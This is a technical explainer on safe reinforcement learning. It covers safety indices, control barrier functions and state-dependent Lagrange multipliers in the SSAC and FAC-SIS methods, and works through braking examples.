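# Learning Safety Certificates Together with State-Dependent Lagrange Multipliers in Safe Reinforcement Learning

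## Safe sets, energy functions and constraints that hold at every state

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits that the agent must respect while it pursues the reward. For example, a delivery robot should reach its goal quickly and should never run into anyone. Most methods limit how much harm the agent does on average. Since 2021, Haitong Ma, Changliu Liu and colleagues have produced much of a smaller body of work with a stricter requirement, based on energy functions from control engineering. An energy function gives a number that is low when the system is safe and high when it is in danger, and the action at every state must keep that number low or bring it down. Each state therefore has its own penalty weight, or Lagrange multiplier,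 which a neural network supplies. Some of these methods also adjust the energy function while the agent is still learning to act.

### Average costs and a single multiplier

Researchers usually describe the learning problem as a Markov decision process. At each time step the agent observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and arrives in a next state s′, which depends only on s and a and not on anything earlier. A policy π is a rule for choosing the action in each state. Its value function v^π(s) is the total reward the agent can expect from s onwards under that policy, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

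v^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s ]

The action-value function Q(s, a) is the same sum with the first action fixed at a. Actor-critic methods train two neural networks together. The critic learns to estimate Q from recorded transitions. The actor is the policy, and each update moves it towards actions for which the critic's estimate is higher.

To bring in safety, researchers commonly attach a cost c to each step, say 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and ask for the policy that maximises expected reward subject to a budget d on expected cost:

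E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ] ≤ d

Lagrangian methods handle the budget with a single number λ ≥ 0. They train the policy to maximise expected reward minus λ times the amount by which expected cost exceeds d. During training, they raise λ while expected cost is above d and lower it when expected cost is below d.

Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, stress that such a constraint is weaker than safety at every time step. It also differs from a chance constraint, which bounds the probability of ever leaving the safe region. Suppose the budget allows an expected 0.1 collisions per episode, without discounting. A policy that crashes in one episode out of ten meets the budget exactly, even if every crash happens at the same blind corner. The multiplier λ also puts the same weight on costs at that corner as on an open road.

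Because costs are never negative, setting d to zero requires collisions to have probability zero, but a policy that meets this requirement is hard to learn. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a cost of 1 on collision arrives only after the dangerous action, so the agent has to collect many dangerous samples before it can estimate where the danger lies. A policy that stopped crashing would also stop receiving the penalty, and would lose the information that keeps it away from obstacles. When they ran standard constrained methods with a zero budget in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, none settled at zero violations. This argument applies most strongly to costs that jump from 0 to 1. A cost that rose gradually as the robot sped towards a wall would give warning before the crash,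 and an energy function does roughly that.

The stricter formulation replaces the single budget with a separate constraint at each state. In *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021) note that earlier model-free methods could not solve this problem because they defined their constraints on an expectation over states. In a continuous state space there are infinitely many constraints, each with its own multiplier. The multipliers are therefore represented as a function of the state, λ(s), which a multiplier network approximates.

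### What a distance rule misses

Enforcing a constraint at every state requires a precise definition of safety. The user supplies it as a function φ0, called the original index, and the safe set contains the states where φ0 is at most zero. For collision avoidance, the usual choice is φ0 = d_min − d, where d is the distance to the obstacle and d_min is the smallest distance allowed. With several obstacles, φ0 is the largest of the individual values, which is the value for the nearest obstacle.

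A set is forward invariant if a system that starts inside it never leaves. Designers want a policy that makes the safe set forward invariant, but often none exists. For example, a vehicle is 2 m from a fixed obstacle and closing at 3 m/s. It must stay at least 1 m away, and its brakes can slow it by at most 2 m/s every second. The state meets the specification because φ0 = 1 − 2 = −1, but stopping takes 3²/(2 × 2) = 2.25 m and the vehicle is only 1 m from the limit. Even under full braking, it crosses the limit after about 0.38 seconds at 2.2 m/s and reaches the obstacle at 1 m/s. A state like this, which satisfies the specification but from which every sequence of actions leads to a violation, is called inevitably unsafe.

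Zhao, He and colleagues (2024) point out in *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a safe set restricting only position may contain states from which a vehicle can no longer stop in time. The designer must then find a smaller set that can be made forward invariant, and assign high energy to the inevitably unsafe states so that they fall outside it.

### The decrease condition

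The energy function that marks out this smaller set is a safety index, φ. In the joint-synthesis paper, Ma and colleagues impose the following rule on each transition from s to s′:

φ(s′) < max{ φ(s) − η, 0 }

The positive constant η sets the minimum amount by which high energy must fall at each step. With η = 0.1, a state at φ = 3.5 must lead to one below 3.4. States at φ = 0.05 and φ = −1 must both lead to states below zero, so negative energy may rise as long as it stays below zero.

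The actions that satisfy this decrease condition at a given state form the safe action set for that state. An index is a valid certificate (some papers say "feasible") if the safe action set contains at least one action at every state. It is called a certificate because, by a lemma that Ma and colleagues take from the control literature, if φ is valid then some policy makes the set of states with both φ ≤ 0 and φ0 ≤ 0 forward invariant. The decrease condition itself keeps φ from rising above zero once it is at or below zero. Whether φ0 also stays at or below zero depends on how the designer builds φ.

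The original index φ0 fails the validity test in the braking example when used as its own certificate. The decrease condition does not restrict the controller until it is too late to avoid a violation. Suppose the controller acts every 0.1 seconds. From 2 m, one step of full braking brings the vehicle to 1.71 m and one step of coasting brings it to 1.70 m. Both actions keep φ0 near −0.7, so both satisfy the decrease condition. After three steps of full braking, the vehicle is at 1.19 m and moving at 2.4 m/s. The next step takes it to 0.96 m even under full braking, so the safe action set is empty.

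The condition is convenient for learning because it can be checked on a recorded transition by computing φ before and after the step, without the equations of motion. For collision avoidance, this requires the distance and its rate of change at both moments, which a robot can measure with lidar and a speedometer. Checking an action before taking it is harder because it requires predicting φ(s′).

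### Barriers and indices in control theory

The mathematics behind these rules goes back to a 1942 paper on differential equations by Mitio Nagumo, which Menner and Lavretsky (2024) put into English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) give the result in modern form in *Control Barrier Functions*. Let h be a smooth function that is positive inside a set, zero on its edge and negative outside, with a nonzero gradient on the edge. A system without control inputs stays in the set exactly when ḣ, the rate of change of h, is at least zero everywhere on the edge. In the 2000s researchers rediscovered this idea as the "barrier certificate" and used it to prove that hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with sudden switches, avoid unsafe states.

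Wieland and Allgöwer (2007), in *Constructive Safety using Control Barrier Functions*, extended barrier certificates to systems that a controller can steer. As Ames and colleagues summarise it, their condition amounts to the existence of some input that makes ḣ ≥ 0. Imposed throughout the set, that is a severe restriction. If h is the gap to the car ahead, the gap may never shrink, however large it is. In 2014 Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada, in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*, relaxed the requirement so that a system far from the edge may move towards it, and must slow its approach as it gets near. The version now in general use asks for an input with

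ḣ ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. If α(h) = h, a margin of 4 m may shrink at up to 4 m/s, a margin of 1 m at up to 1 m/s, and a margin of zero not at all. A function h for which such an input always exists is a control barrier function, or CBF.

Also in 2014, Changliu Liu and Masayoshi Tomizuka published the safe set algorithm, which introduced the term "safety index". Its sign convention is the reverse of the CBF's, so φ corresponds to −h. The algorithm leaves the controller's action unchanged while φ is below zero. Once φ reaches zero, it must decrease at a fixed rate. In discrete time, this rule becomes the decrease condition. A common discrete-time barrier rule, in the same sign convention, is φ(s′) ≤ (1 − c)φ(s) for a constant c between 0 and 1. With c = 0.1 and φ(s) = −4, this rule allows φ(s′) to be at most −3.6, whereas the decrease condition allows any value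 below zero.

In *Safe Control Algorithms Using Energy Functions* (2019), Wei and Liu showed that both methods, and the older potential-field and sliding-mode controllers, fit one framework and differ in when and how strongly they intervene. According to them, the safe set algorithm intervenes less often but more sharply, which suits an index with little built-in caution. The barrier method makes smaller corrections over a wider region and works better when the index is already cautious.

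Control engineers usually apply either rule through a safety filter, which checks each action the main controller proposes and replaces any that breaks the rule before it is executed, typically with the nearest action that complies. A filter can be used with a learning agent as easily as with a conventional controller, and it prevents violations from the first training step if its certificate is valid and its predictions are accurate. Many filters need explicit equations of motion to make these predictions. The algorithm of Zhao and colleagues does not, but it still needs a simulator or learned model that it can query for the next state. Ma and colleagues put the decrease condition into the training objective partly to avoid relying on such predictions.

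### Relative degree and the form of the index

The brakes in the example act on acceleration, but φ0 = d_min − d depends only on position. Its first time derivative is the closing speed, which the brake command does not change instantaneously. Its second derivative contains the acceleration, and therefore the command. The relative degree of a constraint is the number of times it must be differentiated before the control input appears, so a limit on position has relative degree two when the input is a force. Ames and colleagues observe that the basic CBF condition assumes relative degree one, and that most safety constraints on robots violate this assumption. One of their examples is a walking robot that must place its foot on a stepping stone, where the constraint is on the foot's position but the motors supply torques.

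The remedy is to put the missing derivatives into the energy function. Liu and Tomizuka's general index has the form

φ = φ0 + k₁φ̇0 + … + k_mφ0^(m)

with enough terms that the last one has relative degree one. The input then acts directly on φ̇. In *SERoCS* (2018), a description of a system for industrial robots that work beside people, this appears as an explicit requirement: the robot's input must always be able to affect the rate of change of the index. The weights must also make every root of the polynomial 1 + k₁x + … + k_mx^m real and negative, which stops φ0 from overshooting zero.

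For collision avoidance, Zhao and colleagues use a modified form with one derivative, and both methods by Ma and colleagues adopt it:

φ = σ + d_min^n − d^n − k·ḋ

Here ḋ is the rate of change of distance, negative when the robot approaches the obstacle, so the last term adds energy in proportion to the closing speed. The parameter k sets the weight on speed, σ adds a fixed margin, and n controls how nonlinear the dependence on distance is. All three are positive in the general formula, though setting σ to zero simplifies the arithmetic.

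With σ = 0 and n = 1, φ ≤ 0 means that the closing speed is at most (d − d_min)/k, so the permitted closing speed is zero when the vehicle is at the minimum distance. This is Nagumo's condition for the gap d − d_min. It proves the missing half of the lemma, that a system that begins with φ0 ≤ 0 and keeps φ ≤ 0 cannot cross the limit. The starting requirement on φ0 is necessary because φ can be negative even when the vehicle is already too close. With k = 1.5, for example, a vehicle 0.5 m from the obstacle and retreating at 1 m/s has φ = 1 − 0.5 − 1.5 = −1.

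The same parameters give a very different reading of the original braking state:

φ = 1 − 2 − 1.5 × (−3) = 3.5

The index φ is far above zero where φ0 was −1, but no index can prevent a collision from that state. Under full braking, φ falls as 3.5 − t² after t seconds, and the vehicle still hits the obstacle while its energy is decreasing. The forward-invariance guarantee covers only a system that starts at low energy, so φ is used to keep the vehicle from ever being 2 m from the obstacle with a closing speed of 3 m/s.

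### Choosing k, and what caution costs

The value k = 1.5 comes from the limits of the brakes. When the vehicle closes at speed v under full braking, φ changes at a rate of v − 2k, because the shrinking distance adds v and the braking subtracts 2k. To keep φ from rising at any speed up to 3 m/s, k must be at least 1.5. Zhao and colleagues derive a general design rule for robots moving in a plane, which for n = 1 reduces to the same calculation, top speed divided by maximum braking. Their proof assumes that the interval between control steps is negligible, η is zero and at most one obstacle is critical at a time.

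Liu and Tomizuka's original existence result assumed unlimited control, so any positive k would work. For limited actuators, *Robot Safe Interaction System for Intelligent Industrial Co-Robots* (2018) adds the condition that some available input must make φ strictly decrease wherever φ = 0. At k = 1.5 and 3 m/s, the rate of change of φ under full braking is exactly zero, so a strict decrease, or a positive η, would require a slightly larger k.

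If k is too small, the low-energy set again includes states from which a violation is unavoidable. With k = 0.5, a vehicle 2.5 m away and closing at 3 m/s has φ = 0 and counts as low-energy, but it needs 2.25 m to stop and has only 1.5 m available. Even full braking cannot prevent φ from rising in that state, so the certificate is invalid.

A valid k can make the index more cautious than necessary. At 3 m/s the index with k = 1.5 requires 1 + 1.5 × 3 = 5.5 m of distance, where 1 + 2.25 = 3.25 m would be enough. The excess arises because the required distance grows linearly with speed, while real stopping distance grows with the square of speed. A vehicle that follows the boundary φ = 0 therefore brakes fully only at 3 m/s and more gently as it slows, using a third of its braking power by 1 m/s. Changing the exponent can increase the excess. With n = 2, the exponent that Wei and Liu used in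 their benchmark, the design rule gives a k of about 27.3 in this example, and the required distance at 3 m/s grows to about 9.1 m.

A designer who knows the dynamics can do better by including the braking distance in the barrier. Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada did this for cruise control. Their rule requires a gap in metres of half the speedometer reading in km/h, which is 43.2 m at 24 m/s. If the car ahead is travelling at 13.9 m/s and braking may not exceed 0.3 g, their barrier adds 17.4 m of braking distance. This barrier is still conservative, because the gap left after braking must satisfy the rule for the speed before braking. For the simpler stopping problem, the analogous function h = d − d_min − v²/4 is −1.25 at the original state and reaches zero at exactly 3.25 m.

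Ames and colleagues describe a more general construction in their 2019 overview. The designer picks a fallback manoeuvre, such as full braking, and defines h at each state as the smallest safety margin along the motion that the manoeuvre produces from that state. In the braking example this again gives −1.25. Most systems have no closed formula for h, so the designer must simulate the manoeuvre and estimate the gradient of h numerically, and this computation becomes hard as the number of state variables grows.

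For robots with many joints or unmodeled dynamics, there is no stopping-distance formula, and k is hard to set by hand. In *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024) list among the main limitations of CBF methods that barrier functions are hard to craft and that designers rarely know in advance how large a safe set the system could support. They argue for learning the functions from data for these reasons.

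## Training a policy against a fixed safety index

In safe set actor-critic (SSAC), which Ma and colleagues introduced in their zero-violation paper of November 2021, the designer chooses the safety index φ before training starts, including the weight k on closing speed. The algorithm then searches for the best policy that obeys the decrease condition for that φ, learning only from recorded transitions.

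Let the excess g be the amount by which an action breaks the decrease condition:

g(s, a) = φ(s′) − max{ φ(s) − η, 0 }

A positive excess is a breach and a negative one is room to spare. SSAC then solves this problem:

maximise E[ v^π(s) ] subject to g(s, π(s)) ≤ 0 at every state s in D

where D contains all the states that can occur. The decrease condition itself has a strict inequality. Optimisation needs ≤, because under a strict limit there is usually no best action, only actions that come ever closer to the limit.

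Ma and colleagues use the index with n = 2, k = 1, σ = 0.04 and η = 0. With η at zero, high energy only has to stop rising. This condition is easier to satisfy than one with a positive η, but it doesn't force energy to return steadily to a low level.

### One multiplier for every state

A Lagrangian adds one penalty term to the objective for each constraint. With a continuum of states, the sum of penalties becomes an integral:

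L(π, λ) = −E[ v^π(s) ] + ∫_D λ(s) g(s, π(s)) ds

Training adjusts the policy to decrease L and the multipliers to increase it, keeping the multipliers nonnegative. If training converges to a saddle point of L, the policy there solves the constrained problem.

No learning algorithm can evaluate this integral, because that would require the policy's excess at every point of a region whose extent is unknown. The algorithm does have a sample of visited states, so Ma and colleagues move the penalty inside the expectation:

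L′(π, λ) = E_s[ −v^π(s) + λ(s) g(s, π(s)) ]

*Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper that introduced the group's multiplier network, gives the justification. Let f(s) be the probability density of state s in the sample. The expectation weights each state's penalty by f(s), so L′ is the Lagrangian of a problem with the constraints f(s)·g(s, π(s)) ≤ 0. Dividing by f(s) recovers the original constraint wherever f(s) is positive. Where f(s) is zero, the constraint becomes 0 ≤ 0, which every action satisfies.

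States that never enter the sample are therefore unconstrained. The policy network still outputs an action there, but it extrapolates that action from other states. A state that appears once in a million steps is formally constrained, but it contributes so few updates that in practice it differs little from an unconstrained one.

A single multiplier would turn the penalty into λ·E[g], so slack at some states could offset violations at others. If half the sampled states have an excess of 0.1 and the other half −0.1, the average is zero and λ does not change. Summing only the positive excesses would prevent this. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, object that one weight for the whole state space still tends to produce policies that are too cautious in safe regions and unsafe in hazardous ones. In theory,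 a large enough weight on the positive excesses would enforce every constraint, so their objection concerns training, not the location of the optimum.

The feasible actor-critic paper has some evidence on averaging, although its constraint was a limit on accumulated cost rather than a decrease condition. In one Safety Gym task, a robot collected bonuses in an arena with static and moving obstacles, and at most 10% of its steps were allowed to be dangerous. A standard method with one multiplier kept the average cost close to the limit, but about half of the sampled states were above it. Of 100 test episodes with the trained policy, 52 broke the 10% limit. With a multiplier network, only 3 did, and the average return fell from 18.8 to 17.1. In a second task, the multiplier network reduced the number of episodes over the limit from 69 to 8, but the return fell much more, from 12.5 to 7.5.

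### Four networks and their losses

SSAC builds on soft actor-critic, an algorithm that rewards the policy for keeping some randomness in its actions so that it continues to explore. SSAC stores past transitions in a replay buffer and draws a batch from it for every update.

The reward critic Q(s, a) learns as it does in soft actor-critic. Its training target is the reward plus the discounted estimate at the next state, with a bonus for randomness:

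r + γ[ Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′|s′) ]

where a′ is an action drawn from the current policy and α sets the size of the bonus.

The safety critic Q_c(s, a) predicts the excess. Its loss is the mean squared difference between the prediction and the value in the buffer:

E[ ( Q_c(s, a) − [ φ(s′) − max{ φ(s) − η, 0 } ] )² ]

This is an ordinary critic loss with the discount factor set to zero. The algorithm computes the target from the values of φ before and after the step, without any estimate of later steps.

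The buffer records the excess only for the action that the agent took, but improving the policy requires knowing how the excess would change if the action were slightly different. The safety critic is trained on the recorded values to predict the excess as a function of the action, so its gradient with respect to the action gives this change. A dynamics model could also be used, but it would have to predict the whole next state, while the critic predicts a single number.

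The policy update minimises

E[ α log π(a|s) − Q(s, a) + λ(s) Q_c(s, a) ]

over states from the buffer and actions from the current policy. Where λ(s) is zero, this is plain soft actor-critic. Where λ(s) is large, the policy shifts towards actions with a low predicted excess, even at the expense of reward.

The multiplier network's update goes uphill on

E[ λ(s) Q_c(s, a) ]

which raises λ(s) where the predicted excess is positive and lowers it where the excess is negative. This update should run more slowly than the policy's, because the excess tells the algorithm whether λ(s) is too low only after the policy has responded to the current λ(s). In the feasible actor-critic experiments on obstacle avoidance, the critics learned at every step, the policy at every fourth and the multiplier network at every twelfth.

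Nothing in this loop blocks an action, so the agent executes whatever the policy proposes, even early in training when the safety critic and the multipliers are still wrong. The zero violations that Ma and colleagues report are for the finished policy.

The networks' inputs must include the measurements that φ uses, which are the distance to the obstacle and its rate of change. In the braking example with k = 2, a vehicle 7 m from the obstacle has φ = 0 if it is closing at 3 m/s and φ = −4 if it is closing at 1 m/s. A network that received only the distance would have to output the same multiplier for both.

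The method also relies on deterministic dynamics, which the joint-synthesis paper assumes explicitly. A network that minimises squared error learns the average of its targets. If an obstacle can swerve in a way that the observation does not reveal, Q_c converges to the excess averaged over the possible swerves. An action can then satisfy the learned constraint and still raise the energy for some of those swerves.

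### An early signal in place of a delayed cost

In the braking example, the excess turns positive long before a 0/1 cost would. With k = 2, a vehicle that coasts towards the obstacle from far away at 3 m/s reaches zero energy at 7 m, and every 0.1-second step of coasting after that has an excess of 0.3. From 7 m, the vehicle can coast another 3.75 m before full braking would be too late. A 0/1 cost would stay at zero for two seconds, until the vehicle reached the 1 m limit.

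The excess g is also negative wherever the constraint is satisfied with a margin, so SSAC's multipliers can decrease as well as increase. With a 0/1 cost and a limit of zero, the accumulated cost could never fall below the limit, so no update would lower λ(s) and an early overestimate would be permanent.

Feasible actor-critic had state-dependent multipliers before SSAC, but it constrained the cost value, the discounted sum of future costs from a state:

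v_C^π(s) = E[ c₀ + γ_c c₁ + γ_c² c₂ + … | s₀ = s ] ≤ d

In the obstacle tasks, the costs were 0 or 1, γ_c was 0.99 and d was 10, which corresponds to allowing 10% of steps to be dangerous. The critic for v_C must compute its target from its own estimate at the next state, so a collision affects the estimates for earlier states only gradually, and the correct values change whenever the policy does. By contrast, the excess depends only on φ and the physics, so while the index is fixed, a transition recorded early in training gives as good a target for Q_c as one recorded at the end.

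SSAC can use a critic that predicts only one step ahead because the index already accounts for later danger through its weight on closing speed. The earlier method used a discounted sum for this. However, SSAC cannot correct an error in the index. With k = 0.5, the safety critic could predict every excess perfectly and the policy would still drive at low energy into states where the vehicle cannot stop.

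Fischer, Steiner and colleagues (2025) combined the two approaches for simulated highway driving in *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)*. They used the excess as the cost, learned a state-dependent multiplier, and had the critic sum the cost over time, as in feasible actor-critic. Because this cost can be negative, a policy can keep lowering the total by moving further from traffic. To prevent this excessive caution, they clipped each step's cost to at least −0.1. Clipping limits how much a safe step can offset a breach, but without discounting, ten steps at −0.1 still cancel one breach of size 1.

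Their trained policy, driving on its own, collided or left the road in 31% of test episodes in light traffic and 54% in dense traffic. It is hard to tell which part of the method caused these failures. They did not prove that their index was valid, and it ignores the closing speed along the road unless both cars are in the same lane, so the energy can jump when the car changes lanes. Still, the result suggests that an energy function and a multiplier network are not enough by themselves to bring violations near zero.

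### What the size of a multiplier means

At the optimum, every state for which a suitable action exists satisfies

λ*(s) · g(s, π*(s)) = 0

This property, complementary slackness, means that at least one of the multiplier and the excess is zero. If the best action satisfies the constraint with room to spare, the multiplier is zero and the policy maximizes reward alone. If the constraint rules out a more rewarding action, the excess is zero and the multiplier is positive and finite. If no action satisfies the decrease condition, the excess stays positive whatever the policy does, so every update raises λ(s) and it grows without bound. In practice the algorithm therefore needs a cap, λ_max. In the joint-synthesis paper, Ma and colleagues set this cap above the largest finite multiplier.

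The braking example is small enough to work out by hand. The vehicle is 2 m from the obstacle and closing at 3 m/s, the controller acts every 0.1 seconds, and η, σ and n are 0, 0 and 1. Let b be the braking, between 0 and 2 m/s², and let the reward for the step be −b, with later rewards left out. After one step the speed is 3 − 0.1b and the distance is 1.7 + 0.005b. Putting these into φ = 1 − d + k × (closing speed) and subtracting the old value gives

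g = 0.3 − 0.005b − 0.1kb ≤ 0

The 0.3 is the energy the vehicle gains by moving closer. Braking removes 0.005b by keeping the distance slightly larger and 0.1kb by reducing the speed.

With k = 2 the constraint is 0.3 − 0.205b ≤ 0, so the least braking that satisfies it is b ≈ 1.46. One more unit of braking lowers the reward by 1 and the penalty by 0.205λ. The multiplier is the value at which these two changes are equal, λ = 1/0.205 ≈ 4.9.

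With k = 1 the constraint is 0.3 − 0.105b ≤ 0, which requires braking of at least 2.86 m/s². The brakes can supply only 2 m/s², so the constraint is violated by at least 0.09. Once λ passes about 9.5, the policy brakes as hard as it can, but the violation remains, so λ keeps increasing until it reaches its cap.

| k | Distance at which φ = 0 (closing at 3 m/s) | Braking required (m/s²) | Multiplier |
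|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 m | 2.86, not available | grows to the cap |
| 1.45 | 5.35 m | 2.00 | 6.7 |
| 1.5 | 5.5 m | 1.94 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 7.0 m | 1.46 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 10.0 m | 0.98 | 3.3 |

Because g no longer depends on the distance to the obstacle, the required braking and the multiplier are the same for any vehicle closing at 3 m/s whose energy is at or above zero. With k = 2, braking at 1.46 m/s² at 7 m holds the energy at zero, and a policy that continues to satisfy the condition never crosses the 1 m limit. At 2 m, the same braking satisfies the condition with the same multiplier of 4.9, but the vehicle crashes. That state was already inevitably unsafe, since the vehicle crosses the limit at 2.2 m/s even under full braking. A policy that brakes only as hard as the condition requires keeps the energy at 5 and crosses the limit faster, at about 2.5 m/s.

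Conversely, the multiplier can diverge when the vehicle can still be saved. With k = 1, a vehicle 4 m away and closing at 3 m/s has φ = 0 and no action that satisfies the condition, so its multiplier diverges, even though full braking would stop it at 1.75 m, well outside the limit. The multiplier indicates whether some action satisfies the decrease condition for the chosen index at the next step. This matches whether the vehicle can be saved only if the index is a good one.

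In feasible actor-critic, the multiplier applies to a cost value that includes future costs, so it should diverge at any state from which every policy exceeds the cost limit. Ma and colleagues use it as an indicator of such states. In one test episode, moving blocks hemmed in a robot, which turned and waited while its multiplier was high. The multiplier dropped as the blocks moved away. The paper treats any value above 2 as infinite, a threshold based on the average ratio of the reward's gradient to the cost's gradient. Such a threshold is rough because the multiplier depends on the scale of the reward. In the braking example, where the corresponding ratio is 1/0.205, changing the reward to −10b would raise the multiplier at k = 2 to 49 without changing the danger.

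### Why multipliers oscillate

The multiplier of 4.9 is correct, but simple updates do not settle on it. For k = 2 the policy minimises b + λ(0.3 − 0.205b), which is linear in b, so the best choice switches from no braking to full braking as λ rises past 4.88. Suppose λ starts at zero, changes by 5 times the excess at each update, and the policy responds perfectly each time. The multiplier climbs through 1.5, 3 and 4.5 to 6.0 while the vehicle coasts, then falls through 5.45 and 4.90 to 4.35 under full braking, and jumps back to 5.85. Braking averages 1.46 over many updates, but at each update it is either zero or full. A smaller step narrows the swings in λ but does not stop this switching. SSAC's bonus for randomness and its gradual policy updates reduce it.

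Methods with a single multiplier have the same problem, and *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reduces it with a controller that estimates and cancels disturbances. Zhang and colleagues argue that a multiplier network makes the problem worse. Raising λ at a hazard also raises it at safe states nearby, because the network generalises. When the policy moves elsewhere, new training data can erase penalties at states that are still dangerous. And a gradient step on the network's weights does not change λ(s) by the amount the theory requires. Their method, from May 2026, adds a quadratic penalty on the constraint value, which affects the policy immediately, while the multiplier is still adjusting. It also computes a target for each multiplier's next value, max{λ(s) + ρF(s), 0}, where F is the constraint value and ρ the weight of the quadratic penalty,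 and trains the network by regression towards that target.

With F = g and ρ = 5, this recipe stops the switching in the braking example. The multiplier rises from 0 through 1.5, 3 and 4.5 to 4.88 and stays there, and the braking settles at 1.46, because the squared term gives the policy's objective, previously a straight line, a single lowest point. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, and found much steadier training than with the multiplier updates of feasible actor-critic. When they kept the quadratic penalty but replaced the regression with ordinary gradient ascent, the oscillations grew again. Their multipliers also rose around obstacles as the robot's speed increased, whereas the older network marked almost the whole arena as dangerous at high speed. In all these experiments they limited a discounted 0/1 cost value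 to 0.1, and they did not test the method with a safety index.

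## Learning the safety index together with the policy

SSAC can only be as safe as the index its designer supplies, and for most robots nobody knows a valid index in advance. Showing that an index is valid usually requires a controller that satisfies the decrease condition, or a model of the dynamics from which to compute one, but training a safe controller requires a valid index. According to Ma and colleagues, some earlier researchers trained certificates using an existing controller, a model or labelled data, while others assumed a valid certificate and trained a policy or built a safety filter around it. For a robot with unknown dynamics, the designer may have neither a valid certificate nor the means to train one.

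Their joint-synthesis algorithm of November 2021, called FAC-SIS, starts with an imperfect index and an untrained policy and improves both. SIS stands for safety index synthesis. Ma and colleagues published it at the 2022 Learning for Dynamics and Control conference. The index keeps the form

φ = σ + d_min^n − d^n − k·ḋ

but σ, k and n are now variables that training adjusts, along with the weights of the neural networks.

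### A loss for the certificate

The algorithm needs a number that measures how far an index is from being valid. With g as the excess over the decrease condition, Ma and colleagues use

J(φ) = E_s[ max{ g(s, π*(s)), 0 } ]

where π* is the optimal policy for the current φ. Negative excesses count as zero, so slack at one state cannot cancel a breach at another. If φ is valid, π* satisfies the condition everywhere and J is zero. In the braking example with k = 1, a vehicle 2 m from the obstacle and closing at 3 m/s has an excess of 0.09 even under full braking, so this state contributes 0.09 to the average.

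This definition has a gap when φ is invalid, because no policy then satisfies all the constraints and there is strictly no optimal safe policy π* to evaluate. Workshop slides by Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), titled *Joint Synthesis of Safe Control Policies and Safety Certificates*, avoid this by using the smallest average violation that any policy could achieve. In practice, the two definitions give nearly the same result if the penalty on violations is large. At the 2 m state, for example, full braking gives the smallest excess and is also the best action once the multiplier exceeds about 9.5.

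### One Lagrangian for the policy, the multipliers and the index

Ma and colleagues show that the Lagrangian used to train the policy already nearly contains J, the objective for the index, so training doesn't need to alternate between two separate objectives. They treat the index φ as a third variable of SSAC's Lagrangian, which becomes L′(π, λ, φ).

Suppose that the policy and the multipliers have reached their optimum for the current φ. At a state where some action satisfies the decrease condition, complementary slackness makes λ*(s)·g zero, so the state adds no penalty. At a state where no action does, g is positive and λ*(s) has grown to its cap, λ_max. The remaining penalty is λ_max times the unavoidable violation:

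L′(π*, λ*, φ) = λ_max · J(φ) + Δ, with Δ = −E_s[ v^π*(s) ]

If the cap were below some finite multiplier, a state with a suitable action could reach it while the policy still violated the constraint.

Ma and colleagues treat Δ as a constant that does not depend on φ. Lowering L′ is then the same as lowering J, and the whole of training becomes one problem:

min over φ, max over λ, min over π, of L′(π, λ, φ)

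However, Δ depends on φ, because a different index leads to a different optimal policy. In the braking example, the reward is the negative of the braking. Up to k = 1.45, the vehicle brakes fully at the 2 m state, so Δ is constant at 2. Beyond 1.45, J is zero and the braking needed to hold the energy level falls as k grows, to 1.46 m/s² at k = 2 and 0.98 m/s² at k = 3. L′ falls with the braking, so it has no minimiser, although every k from 1.45 upwards minimises J at this state.

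The joint-synthesis paper cites the envelope theorem to justify treating the two as equivalent. By this theorem, the slope of an optimised quantity can be found by holding the optimised variables fixed and differentiating only where the parameter appears explicitly. This gives the correct slope of L′, but that slope includes every state with a positive multiplier. J leaves out the states among these where the constraint is satisfied exactly and only reduces the reward.

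### Three updates at three speeds

Training follows three gradients. Two are the gradients of SSAC's losses, downhill for the policy and uphill for the multiplier network. FAC-SIS adds a third for the index parameters σ, k and n, written together as ζ:

G_ζ = λ(s) ∇_ζ [ φ(s′) − max{ φ(s) − η, 0 } ]

The algorithm adjusts the index's parameters k, σ and n by gradient descent, using this gradient. It needs no model of the robot, because it can compute how the excess would change with each parameter from the distances and closing speeds at s and s′.

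The positive part in J does not appear in G_ζ. The multiplier replaces it, because λ(s) should be zero wherever the policy satisfies the condition with a margin. Learning the index also removes a convenience of SSAC, whose fixed index kept the safety critic's target for a recorded transition constant. The target now changes whenever σ, k or n changes.

The nested problem calls for a policy that has nearly settled before the multipliers move, and multipliers that have nearly settled before the index moves. Ma and colleagues approximate this with update intervals and learning rates:

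| | Updated every | Learning rate, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 3 gradient steps | 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Multiplier network | 12 gradient steps | 5 × 10⁻⁶ throughout |
| Index parameters | 24 gradient steps | 8 × 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

Dividing each learning rate by its update interval gives a rough speed per gradient step. At the start, this is 10⁻⁵ for the policy, 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ for the multipliers and 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ for the index, so the index is only slightly slower than the multipliers. By the end, the index is ten times slower than the multipliers, but the policy's speed has dropped to 3.3 × 10⁻⁷, slightly below that of the multipliers. The convergence theorem assumes that the speeds are more clearly separated than this. Ma and colleagues also clip the gradients so that one update moves the parameters by no more than the learning rate.

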